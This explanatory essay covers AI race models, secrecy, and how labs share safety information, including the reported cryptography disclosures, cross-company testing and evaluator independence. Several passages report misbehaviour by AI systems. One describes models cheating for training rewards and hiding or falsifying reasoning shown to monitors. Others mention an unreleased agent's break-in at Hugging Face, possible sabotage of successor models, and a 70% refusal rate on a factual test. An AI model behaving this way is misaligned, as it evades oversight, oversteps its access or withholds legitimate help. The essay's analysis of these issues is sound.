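In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption for a race between two states. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are their scores, the first state's chance of winning is:

exp(m*k*₁) / (exp(m*k*₁) + exp(m*k*₂))

Here m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that is 0.3 ahead wins 57% of the time if m is 1, 86% if m is 6 and more than 99% if m is 20. When m is lower, luck matters more and cutting precautions gives less advantage, so both states are more careful.

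Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of competitors' abilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. In the case they plotted, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge was safer until m, which measures how decisive a lead is, reached 6. AI companies might be on either side of that threshold. Doubling computing power has fairly predictable effects, which suggests that small leads are decisive, but an advance that depends on a new idea could come from a company that is behind.

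The study uses examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the United States discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States had over 1,000 by 1965, so it built most of them after learning the truth, which suggests the buildup was not only a race against imagined progress.

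The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that a rival was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower responded by giving the country's delayed satellite project a higher priority, the opposite of the effect that advocates of openness might hope for. An American satellite reached orbit four months after Sputnik, following a failed attempt in December. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because other differences between the races could explain what happened.

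The results also change if a state can cause a disaster without winning the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that each state then takes fewer precautions, because its own care does less to protect it from the other's carelessness. Their level of safety can fall by half when neither state knows its own or the other's ability, enmity is at its maximum, and both contribute equally to the danger. This version of the model may suit AI better, because a company's experiments can cause harm long before anyone reaches a final goal.

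A large lead may not make a follower cautious. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a moderately hostile state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of that work as finding that a larger gap between very hostile states increases the risk. If so, a leader that keeps its methods secret could make a very hostile rival more reckless.

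### The assumptions behind the disagreement

People often disagree about secrecy because they fear different things. Those who most fear a terrorist with a downloaded model will want companies to withhold dangerous weights, while those who most fear one company controlling advanced AI may accept some misuse in exchange for spreading the technology more widely.

People who share the same fear of an AI race can still disagree about how the companies in it will behave. Secrecy gives the leading company time, but the benefit depends on whether the company uses that time to make its AI safer and on who is close behind. If its only close competitor is equally secretive and capable, keeping methods from everyone else won't give the leader much room to pause.

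They may also disagree about how much better it is to win than to come second. In the earlier model of two labs, a lab loses little by publishing when the runner-up earns nearly as much as the winner, and in *Racing to the Precipice* teams take fewer risks when a rival's success isn't so bad for them. Both arguments for secrecy are weaker if AI companies expect to keep sharing a market, and stronger if one company could use its AI to build better AI and pull permanently ahead.

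### How far ahead are the internal models?

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of how well the company's models, including an unreleased one, predict text. Pachocki suggested that companies use such measurements to set limits, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Errors on a test drawn from OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year on OpenAI's logarithmic scale until early 2026, and have fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

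Anthropic followed on 4 December with its own curve, which its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan noted that this kind of measurement leaves out what models learn later through reinforcement learning, and warned against AI repeatedly improving itself without human oversight.

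Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, noted that an internal model scored 186.3 on a broader Anthropic index of ability, while the best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Lifland compared the 6.9-point gap to the difference between Anthropic's Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A commenter calculated that a further model following the same trend would have reached about 185 by mid-November. The internal model therefore seems to be roughly one normal release ahead of the public one.

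A gap of that size could come from ordinary product development, because a company needs time to test a model before selling it. Anthropic had internal models ahead of its products in the summer too. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reported in August that an Anthropic risk report described an internal "Model 2" that outperformed Mythos 5. It matters more whether Anthropic will release models as strong as the November one or keep them for itself.

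### Would companies keep their best models?

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates said the models had become better at cheating to earn rewards during training, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders wanted to keep future frontier models internal, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

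Two dozen sources can't show what most employees think, and worried employees may be more likely to talk to a reporter. But several of the sources feared that executives would choose profit over safety, which weakens the argument that secrecy gives a leader time to be careful. The companies' replies were more encouraging. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to improve security.

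Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An unreleased OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face supports this. Withholding the weights would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI itself was running the model.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that if a company doesn't trust a model enough to let the public use it, it shouldn't trust that model to build a more capable successor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that companies wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to build its successor. Patel would also require the company to release the model to the public for at least 90 days first. The public model could still refuse to help with advanced AI research, so foreign competitors would not gain a research assistant.

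Patel's argument works well for a model that deceives its own developers, since they are at least as exposed to it as the public, but less well for misuse. A model that follows instructions could be safe with a few hundred vetted employees and dangerous with millions of customers, some of whom want to build a weapon. Patel replies that monitors too weak to catch those customers would also be too weak to catch a model sabotaging its successor. But a company can watch its own research more closely than it can watch its customers' private conversations.

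Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. Preparing a release takes work that doesn't advance the company's own research, and the public may object to models that replace workers. As progress speeds up, each month of delay also means a larger difference in ability.

Researchers had predicted something similar before these models existed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models that could meaningfully contribute to AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave more mixed answers. The abstract has a different count, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments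 to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use.

The most common reason researchers gave for expecting secrecy was competitive advantage, mentioned in 12 interviews. In ten, they said that computing power was limited, so a company serving customers would have less for its own research. One estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. Researchers raised the danger of AI abilities spreading in only six interviews. As reasons against expecting secrecy, they mentioned companies' need for revenue in ten interviews and possible government intervention in seven.

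Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, but the balance of reasons suggests that companies might keep their strongest models internal even if safety were no concern. A company that did so would give up sales to gain speed, and that choice would not oblige it to spend the time it gained on precautions.

### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, proposed nearly the opposite in *Plan A*, published in July 2026, which recommends that the United States and China regulate advanced AI together. Each would let the other see all its AI research, and they could then agree to ban anything that looked too dangerous. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that everyone could see roughly anything that an AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs. Anyone could also run any experiment that a company's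 researchers could. The model weights would stay protected, even from the researchers, and so would customers' data.

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks giving outsiders full access would make it much easier to decide what is safe. Outside evaluators currently have to justify each question in advance, so they may never learn about a risk they hadn't thought of. With full access, they could explore the research and discuss it with anyone. Rivals' researchers, who may understand the work best, could point out when a company broke the rules. Full access would also make it much harder for a company to train an AI with a hidden loyalty to its owners.

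Cotra acknowledges two large objections. First, the plan would nearly wipe out the value of the companies' intellectual property, which they guard closely. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the details could help other developers. Second, the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China.

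*Racing to the Precipice* suggests another difficulty with total transparency, which would narrow the gaps between teams and let each see how close the others were. When enmity between teams is high, this is the most dangerous combination in the model. *Plan A* would have the two governments agree on limits as well, to avoid this danger. If that agreement broke down after they had shared the research, the race could be closer than before.

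Countries and companies outside the agreement could read the research too. Without the weights, they would have to train their own models, so the cost of computing would offer some protection. But more organisations may be able to afford that training than outsiders have assumed. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and some far fewer.

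Cotra expects governments will probably have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors. This would let companies keep most of their methods secret from competitors, but Cotra warns that it would also make it harder to know whether their AI is trustworthy.

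## Can labs that hide their methods still cooperate on safety?

AI companies can keep their methods secret and still help each other with safety, for example by testing each other's models or warning each other about attacks. A bigger step would be for one company to stop competing and help a rival develop its AI carefully. OpenAI promised in 2018 to do this under certain conditions.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

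OpenAI said in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

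If OpenAI kept this promise, a leader that feared OpenAI more than any other rival could slow down with less risk of losing its lead. A trailing lab also gives up less by dropping out as the leader nears the goal. In the earlier model of two labs, a lab that is one step behind has a 47% chance of winning when the leader has a hundred steps left, but only a 25% chance when the leader has one. Publishing, however, means giving up more as the goal gets closer. A promise to drop out late may therefore be easier to keep than a promise to publish late, though a 25% chance at a very large prize is still a lot to give up.

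OpenAI's commitment to the promise is now in doubt. The principles that Altman published in April 2026 leave it out, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. But the Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in August, and leaving the promise out of a new document is not the same as withdrawing it. Still, Altman seems to favor a different solution from the Charter's, under which OpenAI would help a single project reach AGI first. In an April blog post, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and said the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring.

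Nobody has invoked the promise, and its wording may partly explain why. OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, and it would have to conclude that a competitor was both closer to AGI and careful enough to deserve help. Secrecy makes it hard to judge who is closer, because OpenAI can't inspect Anthropic's or Google's internal models. The curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December show how well their models predict text, which is little evidence of anyone's chance of building AGI within two years.

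OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it assumes that one project is clearly ahead. If two companies are equally close, neither has a duty to stop, though a close race is when stopping would help most. OpenAI also now has investors who expect it to compete, and assisting a rival would presumably mean handing over the methods it has withheld since GPT-4.

### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

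OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated more successfully, at least with the government, when their models found something dangerous to both of them. Much of the internet relies on two kinds of public-key cryptography, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. RSA is secure only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers efficiently, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different hard problem. A large quantum computer could break both, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, has approved "post-quantum" replacements based on other mathematics. Many systems have not switched yet.

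*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios report, describes private talks since the summer between AI companies and the Trump administration. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

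VandeHei could not determine whether every company had agreed. A Reuters story, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, reports that all three did. Its anonymous sources said that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October and that Google nearly stopped its cryptography research in November.

The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA, the national cyber director's office and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". A separate NSA notice urged the operators of classified and military systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that accompanying guidance told them to find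 and remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites commonly use. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) lists eight technology companies that endorsed the government's call that day: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each posted a joint statement. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) called it rare. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses, which had always existed in the underlying mathematics, while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They would also move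 their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years sooner than planned.

Withholding the dates keeps outsiders from knowing which company was first, or how long the government knew before it warned anyone. Both companies gave up a public claim to being first, though in mathematics they had been publishing proofs of the same conjecture on the same day.

They had good reasons to act differently. Neither company could sell an attack on encryption, and both need encryption to protect their customers and their model weights. Each had found weaknesses itself, so neither gave the other a head start by admitting that they existed. The companies may not have shared any technical details with each other. Both reported to the government, which could compare the findings and advise on timing without passing one company's methods to the other. Gregory Breit's committee played a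 somewhat similar role for American fission papers in 1940.

Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that the secret may not last. A third company with a similar model might find them too, and the statement said that "American labs are not the only research labs". By announcing the discovery, the government and the companies also let everyone know that there was something to find, much as OpenAI let its competitors know that reasoning models worked when it announced o1.

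### What defenders don't know

The main criticism is that people who run computer systems still don't know which ones are affected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reported that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards. Nor had they said whether the discoveries broke those standards or only weakened some of the assumptions behind them. He described an "information vacuum" that people online had filled with increasingly dire speculation. On 3 December, NIST said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon set earlier dates for retiring the older standards, but it didn't name any algorithms.

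*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what informed people were saying. No guess about which algorithm is affected has been confirmed.

| Who | How serious it is | What is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Three US agencies | No immediate and widespread threat | Some cryptography in current use |
| NSA, in its separate notice | "A significant threat", together with quantum computing | Not named |
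| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | New and valid, but no immediate threat | Algorithms in current use |
| Matthew Prince, head of Cloudflare | Serious | Advises people to assume RSA and elliptic curves |
| Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA | A strategic priority, not an emergency | Not named |
| Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library | Possibly an attack that needs no quantum computer | 256-bit elliptic curves, inferred from the NSA's guidance |
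| Bruce Schneier, a security expert | "Broken", in the cryptographer's sense | The P-256 elliptic curve, according to a source he considers reliable |

The British assessment comes from Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technical officer. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his remarks from the Financial Times. Because the NSA had briefed the centre, his confirmation is stronger evidence than the guesses, but not fully independent. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

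There is a reasonable case for not naming the algorithm. Naming it would show attackers where to look, and the advice to defenders is to move to the post-quantum standards whichever algorithm it is. But an organisation with thousands of systems can't replace everything at once, and it could choose a better order if it knew which were most exposed. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. The secrecy may also protect less than intended, if Valsorda could work out the likely target from the government's own guidance.

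A separate discovery made the advice more confusing. On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Johnson reports that the papers describe theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, including ML-KEM, which is part of the NSA's migration plans. Outside cryptographers found the work interesting but saw no threat to anything in use, and the companies say it is unrelated to the withheld findings. Still, within three days the public heard that post-quantum algorithms were slightly weaker than expected and that it should adopt them sooner. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice because all the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new.

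Soghoian also objects to the NSA's role. The agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that others don't know about. Only people with access to classified information can say whether it already knew of these weaknesses. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and he wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA. He says the outsiders who know the details have had to promise secrecy and risk losing access if they talk.

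The NSA may go further. Reuters' sources said it was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and a "first look" at significant findings. It had shown the companies its proposals, but Reuters could not determine whether they would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Academic cryptographers, who wanted to publish, largely outlasted a voluntary review scheme in the 1980s. An AI company that already keeps its methods secret has less reason to resist.

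The two companies nevertheless defended this kind of research in their statement, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They didn't mention that they had reportedly paused the research themselves. Altman said on a podcast the next day that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when".

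VandeHei describes the arrangement as something like a secret regulatory regime. He reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He considers this smart and proactive. The arrangement shows that companies will disclose a danger to a government before they disclose it to anyone else. But if the government rejects a model privately, other developers can't learn what was wrong with it.

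### Testing each other's models

Companies can also check each other's work without a government as an intermediary. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Each gave the other API access with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and neither had to reveal how it had trained its models.

The tests found faults in both companies' models. Anthropic judged OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be about as well behaved as its own or better, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models refused much less often but gave more wrong answers. A company that tested only its own products might have missed these differences,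 because staff tend to test for problems they already have in mind. Bostrom makes this argument for outside scrutiny, which in this case came from a direct competitor.

The exercise covered only models that were already on sale. If the most dangerous behaviour appears first in internal models, a competitor would have to test those models before release to catch it. The competitor would then learn how far ahead the other company was, which is what companies have most reason to hide in a close race.

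Researchers at competing companies write safety papers together too. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, among others, published a position paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. The paper urged developers to preserve this reasoning to help catch bad intentions, and warned that some kinds of training could make it less reliable. Such a paper can help other developers but gives away little of commercial value, because it doesn't explain how to build a stronger model.

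### The Frontier Model Forum and competition law

The companies also cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. For example, a company that discovers a way to trick its model into ignoring its safeguards can warn the others, whose models may have the same flaw.

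Members can keep exchanging warnings like this because the sender loses little and any member may one day need one. Favours between rival labs can last for the same reason in the earlier model. But the members exchange the information privately, so outsiders can't judge how much they share or whether they hold back the most embarrassing cases. The six companies include none of the Chinese developers that publish their best models.

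Competition law limits cooperation on safety. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule. Telling competitors about a software flaw is fairly safe. In 2014, the two American competition agencies said properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies take a much bigger legal risk if they discuss prices or release dates, or agree to hold a product back.

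Competition law therefore makes it hardest to agree on the measures that would slow a race most. If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other not to release models above a certain ability, a court might treat the promise as a safety measure or as an agreement between two leading sellers to restrict supply. OpenAI's Charter raises the same problem, because it describes a company agreeing with a rival to stop competing. The pause in cryptography research is easier to defend, since each company could adopt it separately at the NSA's request without promising anything to the others. But an informal request from an agency doesn't automatically exempt companies from competition law. A government that wants a joint pause would do better to require it or to pass a law that permits it.

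### When the safety evidence is a trade secret

Competitors can share a warning without explaining their methods, but an outside evaluator often needs to see more. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and usually gets some material the public doesn't. In its March 2026 review of a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) says it received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic also supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

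METR can have this access and still disagree with the company. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models, and METR thought the survey's sample size and question wording meant it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR also objected that Anthropic had not accounted for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists further unpublished evidence, including the survey questions and some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

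Redactions don't always matter much to the reader. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions. Readers still had to trust METR that the report included the main evidence.

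In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The assessment relied on Anthropic's internal data, but readers could not check most of it because of redactions the company made to avoid helping other developers.

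Anthropic's reason is plausible. A record of which tasks AI speeds up, and by how much, would show competitors where to spend their money. But outsiders would need the same record to judge whether AI research is about to outpace human oversight. A company can usually publish the results of a test for dangerous chemistry knowledge without revealing how it trained its model. Safety evidence is much harder to separate from commercial secrets when the danger comes from the company's own rapid research progress, so secrecy affects the evidence most in those cases. The redactions prevent other researchers from checking how METR reached its estimate, though they don't make the estimate wrong.

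### Who decides what evaluators publish?

Anthropic and OpenAI accept in principle that evaluators should be independent. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But according to two people familiar with the discussions, both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

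They were mainly concerned about embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for a time and might take what they learn to a competitor. The companies and evaluators discussed having lab employees observe these teams at work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The worry is plausible, since many researchers already move between these companies. But an evaluator who has seen only one company has no basis for comparison, and staff may speak less freely about problems if a colleague is watching. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

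*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide on their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators may say when the cuts were large.

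OpenAI's rule gives readers some protection, because they at least know when a lot is missing. Anthropic's rule for new firms gives less, since a company that can refuse approval can also delay an unwelcome report. Both companies still choose who evaluates them, so an evaluator that hopes for more work has a reason to be accommodating, even if its contract guarantees its independence.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

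California and New York have passed laws requiring some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also give the state, but not the public, summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

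Neither law requires a company to publish its methods. California lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secrets, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A regulator might therefore be able to examine the redacted material later.

California requires developers to report on a new model only if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Anthropic's chief architect says most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, so the company may have no legal duty to publish reports on some of them.
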